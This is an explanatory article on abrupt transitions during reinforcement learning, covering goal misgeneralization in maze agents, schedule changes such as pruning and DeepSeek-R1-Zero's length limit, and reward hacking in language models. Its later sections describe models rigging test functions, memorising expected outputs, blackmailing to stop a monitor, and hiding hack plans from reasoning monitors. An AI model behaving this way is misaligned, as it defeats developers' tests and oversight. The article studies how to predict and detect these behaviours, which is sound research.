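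The free energy formula describes a learner that assigns probabilities to all possible weights, whereas REINFORCE and PPO adjust a single set of weights in small steps. Chen and colleagues propose the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, that each sudden transition in training has a corresponding switch in the Bayesian posterior. Elliott and colleagues use this hypothesis to make predictions, but say that the precise relationship between the two kinds of learning is still an open question.

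There are partial results for supervised learning. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives conditions under which stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training on small random batches of data, behaves approximately like sampling from a Bayesian posterior. The steps must be small, each batch must be much smaller than the dataset, and the random variation in the updates must change only slowly as the weights move. The learning rate and batch size then set a "temperature" that controls how far the weights move from the best fit. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, find a similar correspondence late in training, but it holds only locally and needs an adjustment for which weight settings training can reach.

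The Bayesian learner can shift its confidence from one region to a distant one as soon as the free energies cross, while an agent has to pass through the policies in between. The agent may therefore reach a better strategy long after the formula predicts, or stop at one that the formula predicts it will skip. Reinforcement learning also has no fixed dataset, because the agent's policy determines which episodes it sees. The cheese experiment used new episodes for every update and adjusted its step sizes with Adam, a common optimisation method, so the supervised results do not apply directly.

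A progression from simple to complex strategies can have other explanations. Chen and colleagues describe earlier work on deep linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse mathematically. Gradient descent in these networks can pass close to a series of saddle points, each with a lower loss than the one before. The networks learn larger patterns in the data first and smaller ones later, which produces plateaus and increasing complexity without any Bayesian learner. Interference between skills can also produce plateaus. A rise in complexity at each transition is therefore consistent with the Bayesian account but does not rule out other explanations.

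### Stopping before the agent learns the goal

If training ends during the corner stage, it produces a competent agent with the wrong goal. Elliott and colleagues point out that in the run they illustrate, stopping at around update 2,000 would have produced a mouse that heads for the corner, although its designer probably wanted it to find the cheese. They argue that more training can replace an agent's strategy instead of just refining it, contrary to the common assumption that an early policy is a rougher version of the final one.

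In goal misgeneralization, an agent remains capable in new situations but pursues a goal its designer did not intend. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) demonstrated this in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper-right corner during training. When the researchers moved the cheese, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. Even when the cheese's position varied within a region around the corner during training, agents still tended to rely on location unless that region was quite large.

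A trained agent can also combine the two goals. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) studied a network trained on mazes with the cheese in the 5-by-5 area at the top right. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the top-right corner and sometimes to the cheese.

In Elliott and colleagues' main runs, a developer could easily notice the problem, because a corner-seeking mouse misses the cheese in about 42% of training episodes. The risk is greater when the episodes that separate the two goals are rare. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), whose maze environment was the model for the simpler grid, proves a general version of this point. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 3% of episodes, a mouse that always goes to the corner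 loses at most 0.03 in average return. Training that only guarantees a policy within 0.05 of the best can therefore produce this mouse.

The corner policy is simpler, which adds to the danger for an idealised Bayesian learner. The learner has more confidence in the corner policy as long as the complexity gap exceeds (*n*/log *n*) × δ*G*, and making the informative episodes rarer reduces the regret gap, δ*G*. If the complexity gap is 200 and the regret gap falls from 0.37 to 0.01, the learner switches after about 250,000 episodes instead of about 4,600. Elliott and colleagues suggest that a similar preference for simple solutions could contribute to reward hacking, for example if a reward model learns that people prefer longer answers instead of learning to recognise good ones.

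Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on episodes where the agent's regret is high. If the mouse ignores the cheese, such a method puts the cheese away from the corner more often, so the mistake loses more reward. They prove that an agent close to minimising its worst-case regret cannot keep the wrong goal in this way. In their experiments, existing methods based on this idea were more robust than training on a fixed mixture of episodes, but they did not always prevent the problem.

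## What does it mean when a change falls at one particular training step?

Elliott and colleagues could predict to within about 9% when their mice would start heading for the corner, so the timing of a transition can be a regular feature of how an agent learns. But a change can also fall at a particular training step because researchers altered the training setup then. If they did only a few runs, the timing may be due to chance, and if they took measurements far apart, several separate changes may look like one.

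### Four explanations and what they predict

A schedule change alters the training setup at a preset step. For example, AlphaZero's learning rate was cut at step 100,000. A schedule change happens at the same step in every run, so any effect will usually appear at about the same time in each.

A learning process can also take a similar time in every run if it consists of many small parts. Suppose a shift in behaviour requires 100 improvements, one after another, and the agent has a 1 in 200 chance of making the next one at each iteration. The shift then takes 20,000 iterations on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,000. If it instead depends on a single discovery with a 1 in 20,000 chance at each iteration, the average is the same but the timing varies much more between agents. Half of them make the discovery before iteration 13,900, and one in ten still has not made it after 45,800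 iterations, the length of a ForageWorld run.

The explanations make different predictions about what would happen if researchers trained more agents, moved the schedule change or logged behaviour more often:

| Explanation | Onsets in other seeds | After moving the schedule change | With more frequent logging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule change | Close together | Onsets move with it | Behaviour changes only after the schedule change |
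| Learning process of regular length | Close together | Onsets stay put | Onsets may come before the schedule change |
| Chance | Widely scattered | Onsets stay scattered | Each run still has its own date |
| Sparse logging | Each measure may have its own typical date | Depends on what causes each change | Measures change at different times |

More than one explanation can be correct. For example, a schedule change might trigger longer travel, and the same logged point might also show better tool-making that began 1,000 iterations earlier.

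Comparing seeds is a good way to rule out chance. If each onset is equally likely to fall anywhere in training, two runs have a 19% chance of changing within 10% of the training period of each other. For three runs the chance is 2.8%, and for five it is about 1 in 2,200. However, more seeds cannot show whether a schedule change or a regular learning process caused the change, because every run follows the same schedule.

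### Did pruning cause the foraging agents' shift?

Simmons-Edler and colleagues list step 20,000 for pruning in their table of settings, and the behaviour shifts at about the same step. They do not discuss the coincidence, and their 2026 account of the work for general readers omits both the pruning step and the timing of the shift.

The table gives no unit for the pruning step, but it is almost certainly measured in PPO iterations. Each iteration updates the weights 32 times, in four passes over the data with eight batches per pass. If the step were measured in these updates, pruning would have begun at iteration 625, 1.4% of the way through training, but the researchers describe it as happening in the middle.

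Pruning 90% of the weights is a large disturbance. It would reduce the agent's recurrent unit from about 1.6 million weights to about 160,000, if the unit's input also consists of 512 values. Simmons-Edler and colleagues removed the smallest weights because the other pruning methods they tested severely degraded performance. Even this method hurt a smaller network with 128 recurrent units. Pruning could plausibly disrupt an agent's habit of waiting near the start. It could also make the agent's movements temporarily more random, so it wandered farther and found distant food more often.

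The researchers do not specify whether they pruned the agents in their behavioural panel. They list pruning among the baseline settings, but they also trained unpruned agents for comparison. The saved settings for the panel's runs would resolve this.

They conclude that pruning left performance and behaviour essentially unchanged, but the figure they cite compares only performance. Similar reward does not establish similar behaviour, because pruned agents could have switched to travelling while unpruned agents kept waiting for nearly the same reward. A plot of distance from the start for both kinds of agent would be much more informative.

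The shift could also have influenced when pruning began, since Simmons-Edler and colleagues timed pruning to start once the baseline agent was performing reasonably. This would be the case if agents had reached that point because they had started to travel. Two dates chosen at random would fall within one logging interval (2,048 iterations) of each other about 9% of the time, but the coincidence is less surprising here because the dates were not independent.

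The agents that could only see ahead provide some evidence against pruning as the main cause. They began to travel far from their starting point earlier than the standard agents did, so probably before iteration 20,000. If so, long-range travel can develop without pruning. Pruning might still have made the change earlier or more abrupt in the standard agents.

Pruning also complicates the finding that the agents' memory of their position improved between about iteration 10,000 and late training. This memory was more accurate in pruned networks than in unpruned ones, so if the late agents were pruned, that could account for part of the improvement.

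Pruning is therefore a second possible cause, and the published evidence cannot separate its effect from that of learning. This does not refute the finding that behaviour changed. The measurements at iterations 18,432 and 20,480 fall on either side of the pruning step, so a change between them could have begun more than 1,500 iterations before pruning or just after it. Testing a checkpoint from iteration 19,999 would help a lot, because if that agent already travelled widely, pruning could not have started the shift.

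### A jump after a longer answer limit

In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) attributed a jump during the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to a schedule change. They trained the model with GRPO on problems whose answers a program could check. The model earned reward for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and final answer in the required format. Each training step used 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Over the 10,400 training steps, the model's average score on a 2024 mathematics competition for American school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

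Guo and colleagues limited the model's answers to 32,768 tokens until step 8,200, then doubled the limit to 65,536. They report that this change caused both performance and response length to jump substantially at that step. They do not describe a comparison run that kept the old limit, but their explanation is still convincing for response length, because the limit acts on it directly.

Raising the length limit could improve the score without the model learning anything. An answer that reaches the limit is cut off before its final result, so it earns no reward for correctness. If 10% of answers reach the old limit and half of those would be correct with more room, doubling the limit could raise the score by 5 percentage points with the same weights. Further training could then gradually make long answers more common, because some that used to fail would now earn reward.

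Researchers could measure the two effects separately by testing the checkpoint from step 8,200 under both limits. Any difference between its two scores would come from the limit alone. Any further improvement at later checkpoints, tested under the longer limit, would come from training.

The training schedule included other changes too. GRPO penalised the model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself, and Guo and colleagues replaced this copy with the latest version every 400 steps. One replacement came at step 8,000, shortly before the new length limit. But they replaced the copy more than 20 times during training, and they report no similar jump at the other replacements. This comparison is possible because the change was repeated, so it can't be made for a single change such as pruning.

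Elsewhere in the paper, Guo and colleagues describe the growth in the model's thinking time as steady and "driven only by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications". This could well be true of most of the run, but it conflicts with their explanation of the jump at step 8,200.

### The "aha moment"

DeepSeek-R1-Zero became well known for what Guo and colleagues call an "aha moment". In their example, an intermediate version of the model stops partway through solving an equation with nested square roots, writes "wait" several times, remarks that it has had an aha moment and starts to re-examine its steps. The researchers associate the moment with a sudden increase in the use of "wait" and present it as a distinct change in how the model reasons.

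*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* reports in its supplement how often the model used ten words that three people had chosen as possible signs of reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "but". The combined count rose gradually, to between five and seven times its starting level. But "wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

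The spikes came at about the same time as the new length limit. The researchers do not discuss this connection in this analysis, but longer answers contain more words of every kind. If the model writes "wait" once every 1,000 tokens and its average answer grows from 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, the count doubles even though the model checks its work no more often. Plotting "wait" per 1,000 tokens would remove this effect. Closely spaced checkpoints between steps 8,000 and 8,400 would also show whether the spikes began before the limit changed.

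Length may not be the whole explanation, because the combined count shows no comparable spike. The longer limit could have favoured "wait" specifically if answers with a lot of re-examination had been reaching the old limit. Alternatively, the model may already have been starting to use the word more when the limit happened to change.

A behaviour that rises suddenly during reinforcement learning may have been learned earlier. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model that had learned to predict text from web pages and e-books. According to the supplement, this text included a large amount of step-by-step reasoning, and some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The base model could therefore have learned to imitate self-reflection before it received any reward.

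In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati says that reinforcement learning can make the correct answer the most probable one if it is already among the base model's 15 most probable answers. Self-reflection could become common in the same way. To test this, researchers could sample thousands of answers from the base model and look for ones that correct their own mistakes. Counting words such as "but" and "however" would not be enough, since they are also common in text without self-correction.

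### Moving the schedule change

The most direct test of a suspected schedule change is to move it. Researchers could train groups of foraging agents that they prune at iteration 10,000, 20,000 or 30,000, along with a group that they never prune. The table shows when the shift would occur under three simple hypotheses:

| Pruning step | Pruning alone causes the shift | Learning alone sets the date | The agent needs both pruning and enough training |
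|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10,000 | About 20,000 | About 20,000 |
| 20,000 | About 20,000 | About 20,000 | About 20,000 |
| 30,000 | About 30,000 | About 20,000 | About 30,000 |
| Never | No shift | About 20,000 | No shift |

All three hypotheses predict the same time for the shift if pruning happens at 20,000, the only setting the foraging study lists. The unpruned group shows whether pruning is necessary for the shift, and the group pruned at 10,000 helps show whether it is sufficient. The results may not fit the table neatly, since early pruning, for example, could slow learning so much that the shift comes later than in agents without pruning.

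In a related supervised learning experiment, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (*Sudden Drops in the Loss*, 2023) trained BERT, a language model that learns to fill in hidden words, with three different seeds. In every run, the loss fell steeply within a fairly short period. At the start of the drop, parts of the network called attention heads began to connect grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Soon afterwards, the network became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

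They dated each onset with the same rule in every run, choosing the step *t* with the largest value of

[*f*(*t* + Δ) − *f*(*t*)] − [*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t* − Δ)]

where *f* is the measure and Δ is a fixed number of steps. If a score is 20 at step 45,000, 22 at step 50,000 and 40 at step 55,000, the value at step 50,000 is 18 − 2 = 16. A fixed rule prevents researchers from choosing each date by eye, which could make the seeds appear to agree more closely than they do.

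The grammatical connections appeared at a consistent time in all three runs. But the runs also shared a schedule in which the learning rate rose over the first 10,000 steps, so their agreement alone could not show that learning set the date. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues then added a term to the loss:

loss = usual loss + λ × attention between grammatically related words

Encouraging the connections with a negative λ made them appear sooner. Discouraging them with a positive λ throughout training prevented the usual transition and kept the network from learning the more complex grammar. The timing of the transition therefore depended on what the network was learning, and the learning-rate schedule alone did not determine it.

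In other runs, they discouraged the grammatical connections only at the beginning of training and varied the step at which they stopped. Stopping at step 3,000 produced a better model than ordinary training, although the advantage faded in longer runs. Networks trained under this pressure went through an early transition at around step 6,000, apparently because they were learning an alternative strategy. Removing the pressure during that transition gave the worst results, and keeping it on longer blocked the grammatical connections for a long time. The same schedule change can help or harm depending on when it happens, so the step at which a behaviour begins may depend on the schedule even if the two don't simply shift together.

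### Branching from a checkpoint

Researchers can also make several copies of an agent just before the suspected transition and train each one separately. For the foraging agents, they could take a checkpoint from iteration 18,000 and train ten copies to iteration 25,000, giving each copy different arenas and random choices. Five copies would go through pruning at iteration 20,000, and the other five would not.

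If only the pruned copies start to travel, pruning probably causes the shift. If all ten copies start within a few hundred iterations of each other, what the agent had learned by iteration 18,000 largely determines when the shift happens. Widely scattered start times would mean that chance events after iteration 18,000 still affect the timing. Chance could also have acted earlier, so the experiment needs starting checkpoints from several seeds. For example, copies of one agent might all shift at iteration 20,000, while copies of an agent trained from another seed all shift at 24,000.

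Repeating the test from earlier checkpoints would show when the timing of the shift becomes predictable. If copies started from iteration 18,000 shift within 300 iterations of each other, but copies started from iteration 10,000 shift up to 8,000 iterations apart, then something between the two checkpoints must largely fix the timing. A researcher could look there for the skill or lucky discovery that makes the later shift possible.

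Branching takes relatively little compute because the copies share the early part of training. Seven thousand iterations are about 15% of a ForageWorld run, so each copy would need roughly four to seven hours on one graphics processor. The saving matters more for large language models. According to the supplement, training DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 101,000 processor-hours, which would cost about $202,000 at rental prices. Branches from step 8,000 that kept or raised the length limit would repeat less than a quarter of its training steps, although each of those steps would take more compute because the answers would be longer.

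A checkpoint for branching must contain the optimiser's state as well as the network's weights. The foraging study adjusts the weights with the Adam optimiser, which keeps running averages of recent gradients. Resetting these averages could disturb the agent in the same way as a schedule change. To check for this, a researcher can restart one copy with nothing else changed and compare it with the original run.

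### Plotting against something other than steps

Training steps are only one way to measure how far training has progressed. Suppose a skill improves by one point for every unit of distance that the weights travel. If raising the learning rate partway through training makes the weights travel ten times as far per step, the skill starts improving ten times as fast per step. Its curve bends sharply when plotted against steps but stays straight when plotted against distance.

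Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues made a similar check by plotting their measures against weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The transitions still appeared, so they did not depend on using training steps as the horizontal axis. Weight norm does not measure how far the weights have moved, however, because they can move a long way without changing their norm, just as a point moving around a circle stays the same distance from the centre.

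The difference between weight norm and total distance travelled matters for pruning. If a layer's weights follow a bell curve centred on zero, removing the smallest 90% reduces the layer's norm by about a third and moves the weights a distance of about three-quarters of their original norm. Norm would be a confusing measure of progress here because it falls, whereas total distance travelled can only increase. On a plot against distance, sudden pruning would leave a wide gap. A change in behaviour across the gap would accompany a very large change in the network, while a steep rise before the gap could not be an effect of pruning.

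If a jump disappears when the score is plotted against the distance the weights have moved, the weights were probably just moving faster then. If the jump remains, a small movement of the weights may have had a large effect on behaviour, but a change in the test or the training setup can also produce a jump that remains. Any immediate gain from DeepSeek-R1-Zero's longer answer limit would appear as a vertical line, because the score would rise while the weights stayed the same.

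Plotting the same change against the number of episodes can make it look more abrupt. In ForageWorld, a change that takes 2,000 iterations covers about 44,000 episodes if agents live for 3,000 timesteps, but only about 4,400 if they live for 30,000. If agents start to live longer when they begin to travel, a plot against episodes compresses everything that follows, and gradual improvement after the shift can look like part of a sudden jump.

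## Do hidden transitions occur when language models are trained by reinforcement?

Language models go through hidden transitions during reinforcement learning. The best-documented ones involve reward hacking, where a model earns high reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the intended task. The jump in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training was visible in its score, but a switch from solving problems to exploiting a flaw can look like ordinary progress on the reward curve.

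### When a solution and a trick earn the same reward

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes reward hacking as a problem of compression. A reward reduces everything developers want from an answer to one number, so a checker that tests only the final result may give full marks to both a valid proof and a fabricated argument.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, built two flaws of this kind into problems from LeetCode, a website for practising programming. In their "overwrite" tasks, the prompt says that a function called run_tests() will check the answer, but does not show the function. The model can write its own version, and one that approves anything earns full reward. In their "lazy" tasks, the model can memorise the example outputs in the prompt instead of solving the problem. The reward in both is

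*R* = 0.5 × [the code compiles] + 3 × [the code passes the real tests or the flawed check]

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if not. Suppose all the code compiles, 60% of answers solve the problem and 20% hack. The average reward is 0.5 + 3 × 0.8 = 2.9. If 20% later solve the problem and 60% hack, it is still 2.9.

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on programming problems, using an incomplete set of tests that it could exploit in three ways. They also scored its answers on a complete set that did not affect training. Its pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 86%, while its pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then collapsed to 12%.

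This transition is obvious in a plot of the complete test results. But developers who had complete tests for every task would train on them, so they can usually check only a sample of answers this carefully.

### Dating the start of hacking

Deng and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers hack. Beigi and colleagues use a lower threshold of 25%, but require two evaluations in a row to reach it. By that rule, sustained hacking began at about step 164, more than 60 steps after the pass rate on the complete tests had started to fall. During those steps, the model wrote more and more answers that passed the incomplete tests but only some of the complete ones. These answers did not count as hacks.

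The definition of a hack matters as much as the threshold. In the overwrite tasks, an answer counts as a hack if it contains a rigged test function, even if the rest of its code is correct. Half the answers can therefore be hacks while most still solve the problem. The definition is much stricter in the lazy tasks, where a hack must pass every example in the prompt and fail every hidden test.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a rule for dating the onset of reward hacking that depends less on any one threshold. Its models learn from a scorer with a deliberately added bias. The rule smooths two measures, the gap between the biased reward and a clean one and the amount of shortcut behaviour, and places the onset at the first step where both pass their thresholds. The researchers applied it with 12 pairs of thresholds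 chosen in advance and took the most common onset step. Five of them also checked, without knowing the results, whether they agreed on when the shortcuts were visible. Onsets varied substantially between types of bias.

### Predicting the onset before training

Deng and colleagues found that knowing how often a model hacks before training is not enough to predict the onset. They collected 325 training runs, with over 19.3 million answers, covering 33 training recipes. A recipe consists of the initial model, the order of the problems and settings such as the learning rate. One model that hacked more often at the start took substantially longer to reach the onset than one that hacked less. The same initial model also reached it at different times under different recipes, and even repeated runs of one recipe differed.

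Deng and colleagues therefore predict a range of onsets instead of a single date. Their simulator, SimHack, ignores the network's billions of weights and tracks only how likely the model is to give each kind of answer to each problem:

1. It starts with estimates of how often the initial model solves each problem, hacks it or does something else.
2. It takes the problems that the recipe schedules for the next training step and draws imaginary answers to them at random, using the current probabilities.
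3. It scores each answer relative to the others for that problem, much as GRPO does.
4. It uses the results to change the probabilities for every problem, including those outside the current batch.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the planned end of training and records when half the answers were hacks. It then starts again with new random draws.

The third step shows why hacking spreads. Suppose the model gives 16 answers to a problem, of which two are correct, two are hacks and 12 fail, and all of them compile. The correct answers and the hacks each earn 3.5 and the failures 0.5, so the average is 1.25 and the standard deviation is about 1.3. Both the correct answers and the hacks therefore get the same positive signal of 1.73.

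In the fourth step, SimHack updates an offset Δ for each problem and behaviour. The offset records how far training has moved the log odds of that behaviour against the "something else" category. Its change is based on

*g* = *A* × Δ + *b*

where *A* strengthens or weakens the change so far and *b* adds a new one. Both depend on the answers just drawn. To calculate them, SimHack stores short lists of numbers for each problem and behaviour, some describing its effect on other problems and some describing how strongly other problems affect it. It learns these lists from real training runs. It also smooths *g* over successive steps and scales it by the learning rate.

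A steady rise in the offset can produce a steep rise in hacking. Take a problem that the model initially solves 20% of the time and hacks 1% of the time, and suppose training has raised the offset for correct answers to 1:

| Offset for hacking | Share of answers that hack |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 3 | 13% |
| 5 | 53% |
| 7 | 89% |

Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, all with the same recipe. They then predicted the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight recipes, simulating each recipe 100 times. For comparison, they trained the larger model ten times with each recipe and used five of the ten runs to predict the other five.

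| Measure | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Loss when predicting early onsets | 7.9% | 8.3% |
| Correlation between predicted and actual order of recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |

The simulation probably predicts onsets better than real runs of the same recipe because onsets vary so much between runs that the median of five poorly predicts the median of the next five. The five runs being predicted are just as noisy. If such medians follow a bell curve, even a perfect prediction of a recipe's typical onset would miss by about 17%. SimHack's 11.3% error is therefore excellent, but probably includes some luck. SimHack had almost no advantage in predicting the 20th percentile, the step by which a fifth of runs have reached the onset. This percentile matters more to a developer who wants to stop training early enough to be safe.

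One recipe with a low learning rate also lowers both average errors. Both methods had an error of exactly zero on it, perhaps because its runs never reached the onset, in which case Deng and colleagues set the onset to the last training step. Without this recipe, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

The ten small runs together took about 133 hours on an A100 graphics processor, compared with 49 hours for one run of the larger model. SimHack also needs the starting probabilities. To estimate them, Deng and colleagues sampled 1,024 answers to each of 992 overwrite problems, about a million answers in total and roughly 20 times as many as the larger model samples in an average training run. Generating answers takes less compute than training on them, and the same answers can be reused for every recipe with the same initial model, so the method makes most sense for comparing many recipes.

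Deng and colleagues used it to compare orders of problems. They designed several orders by hand to delay hacking, picked the four that looked best in simulation and trained real models with them. Hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders. Before it began, the share of correct answers without hacking was 4.7% higher in relative terms. Starting with easy problems made hacking begin earlier. Easy problems can prepare a model for harder ones that need the same skill, but this order also leaves the hardest problems until the end, when few correct answers compete with a hack. Sampling more answers per problem also made hacking begin earlier, probably because the model was more likely to find the hack by chance.

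### Does hacking bring other changes with it?

Learning to hack can coincide with misconduct unrelated to the training task. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The prompt included hints about two hacks: ending the program before the tests ran and returning the expected outputs directly. An honest solution fails an incorrect test, so the reward largely tracks hacking and does not measure the model's behaviour elsewhere.

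Jose and Stastny measured that behaviour by averaging ten scores. Eight came from conversations in which another model probed for misconduct such as deceiving the user. The other two came from office scenarios. In one, the model could blackmail someone to stop the launch of a system that would monitor it. In the other, it could expand its own role by framing a human colleague for breaking financial rules.

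The misalignment score rose alongside hacking, but not in runs that never learned to hack. Most runs lasted only 24 steps, so the timing is coarse. In models that had also been trained on synthetic documents about hacking, misalignment stopped rising once nearly every answer was a hack, probably because GRPO has nothing to reinforce when rewards are equal.

They compared three remedies:

- Patching the flaws kept misalignment low, because the model had nothing to exploit.
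- Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable in this case, did not stop it from hacking. But its misalignment score stayed close to that of models that had never learned to hack.
- Training the model beforehand on about 56,000 synthetic documents, which described hacking as a helpful way to find flaws, did not work. The model spoke favourably of hacking even when challenged, yet became more misaligned after learning to hack. The average scores of these runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents.

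Before training, the model gave the answers the researchers had hoped for, but the documents still failed and the answers were a poor guide to its later behaviour. Interviewing a model before training may therefore be an unreliable way to predict how it will change.

Beigi and colleagues found similar timing when they asked every checkpoint questions unrelated to programming. Misaligned answers became more common at about the same time as hacking, perhaps five steps later. However, some open models have learned to hack reliably with little or no change in their other behaviour, and Jose and Stastny mention another replication in which inoculation prompting had no measurable benefit.

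### Signs that appear before the onset

Beigi and colleagues also looked for earlier warnings. They showed each checkpoint the same set of hacks and asked whether each hack solved the task, whether the flawed tests would accept it, and why. Two other language models graded the replies from 0 to 5. A checkpoint's warning score is the share of hacks for which it got at least 4 on all three questions.

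By the researchers' thresholds, the model began to judge correctness at about step 27, to predict the test results at about step 47, and to explain exploits at about step 103. The combined warning score passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking began. Measurements of the network's internal values showed the same sequence a few steps earlier.

The score gave information about later hacking that the current hacking rate did not. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5% of answers were hacks, the hacking rate 20 steps later was 5% for those with a low score and 37% for those with a high score.

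However, the 40-step lead depends on the two thresholds, and the model could use a hack before understanding it. In an example from Beigi and colleagues, it was already hacking at step 40 while describing its answer as correct, and it acknowledged only later that the answer failed the task but would pass the tests. The score therefore seems to predict when hacking becomes common, not when it first occurs. The pass rate on the complete tests had also peaked about 24 steps before the warning score reached 0.35, although a peak is recognisable only once the decline has begun.

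*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a warning sign that takes much less compute to monitor. Verma trained a language model to answer questions by searching and reading over several turns. In runs that later collapsed, the number of turns per question rose sharply about 15 steps before the reward fell. Verma suggests raising an alarm when the count exceeds 1.5 times its usual level, so a model that normally takes four turns would trigger it above six. This threshold is a rule of thumb from one author's few small runs. They were also unsuccessful runs of a single method, so they provide little evidence of how often healthy training would trigger the alarm.

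Healthy training can change how a model works. *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from OpenThoughts-Agent, a project that trains models to use a computer's command line. The project's 8-billion-parameter model at first looped between thinking and running exploratory commands. Reinforcement learning on short programming problems replaced these loops with a compact routine of exploring, editing the code and submitting it. The reward depended only on whether the final code passed its tests, so the same code earned the same reward whether the model reached it by a direct route or a roundabout one.

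The model also improved, solving 35.7% of a set of real software problems, up from 23.7%. Its change of routine therefore involved more than style, but the test score alone would not have revealed it. Raoof and colleagues do not present the change as an abrupt transition. The example suggests that an alarm for changes in turn count should prompt someone to read some answers rather than stop training automatically.

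Averages can also hide problems that affect only a small part of a model's output. Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes training in which average reward, loss and policy entropy stayed stable while the largest log ratios kept growing in text the model wrote after tool calls. These ratios compare each token's probability under the current policy with its probability under a reference policy.

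Suppose 10% of tokens follow a tool call, and the absolute log ratio between the current and reference policies grows from 0.2 to 2 for a tenth of those tokens while staying at 0.05 for all others. The average over all tokens rises only from 0.05 to 0.07, and the 95th percentile doesn't change because the affected tokens make up just 1% of the total. Among tokens that follow a tool call, the 95th percentile rises from 0.2 to 2. At a log ratio of 2, the probabilities that the two policies give a token differ by a factor of more than seven.

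Microsoft reproduced the pattern only in small, short experiments. The measure also tracks how much the policy changes, not what the model does, so it cannot establish that behaviour shifted. Still, it gives a good reason to plot measures separately for different kinds of situation.

### What to log and how often to test

A behavioural panel for a language model can start with the answers that training already samples at each step. These are enough to calculate answer length, the number of turns, the number of tool calls and the share of answers that a detector flags as hacks. Plotting high percentiles as well as averages, and separating text before and after tool calls, takes little extra work. The most valuable addition is probably a random sample of answers scored by a better test than the one that gives the reward. Verma mentions a run in which reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy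 fell. Scoring such a sample could have revealed this much earlier.

Tests for wider misalignment take more work. Jose and Stastny's measure requires about 100 audited conversations and 200 office scenarios for each checkpoint. It makes sense to run such tests at fixed intervals, and again when a measure that takes less work changes.

How often to test depends on how much warning a measure gives. If an alarm requires two bad results in a row, it can come almost two testing intervals after the change. Testing every 10 steps therefore leaves at least 20 steps to respond when the warning is 40 steps, but could use up all of a 15-step warning. Testing every five steps would leave at least five of those 15. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, nearly every model given the synthetic documents was hacking after 10 to 15 steps, so a test every 20 steps would have missed the entire transition.

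Testing more often also produces more false alarms. Suppose 1% of answers normally look like hacks, and a researcher wants to know when the rate reaches 5%. A rule that raises an alarm when at least eight of 256 answers look like hacks would catch the higher rate about 94% of the time and give a false alarm in only 0.5% of tests. Over 100 tests, though, the chance of at least one false alarm is 37%.

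If one run in ten starts to hack, fewer than a quarter of the runs that trigger an alarm have a real problem. Requiring two alarms in a row reduces the chance of a false alarm to about 0.2% per run, and a single pair of tests still catches the higher rate 89% of the time. These figures hold only if errors in different tests are independent, and a detector that consistently misclassifies some honest style of programming as a hack would raise repeated false alarms.

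A researcher can save a checkpoint at the first alarm, as Verma advises, since this takes few resources, and pause training only at the second. If a review takes one hour of computing time and an undetected transition wastes 20 hours, pausing is worthwhile as long as at least one alarm in 20 is real. If the transition could make a deployed model dangerous, many more false alarms would be acceptable.

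Testing only the finished model is risky because the tests may not cover the behaviour that matters. After a set of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing had not revealed misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for those behaviours, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

The hacking rate can also fall while a model remains prone to hacking, so counting hacks alone can be misleading. Beigi and colleagues took a checkpoint at about step 180, when 40% of its answers were hacks, and continued training with the complete tests as the reward. Hacking fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the warning score hardly moved. After 80 steps with the complete tests, they restored the flawed ones, and hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

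The risk is greater when training rewards or penalises the monitored signal itself. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that penalising a model for openly planning hacks in its reasoning can teach it to hide those plans while it continues to hack. They therefore advise against strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning. Deng and colleagues raise the same concern about adding a hacking detector to the reward. So a developer who sees a warning sign disappear needs to check the model's actions with a measure that was not used in training.
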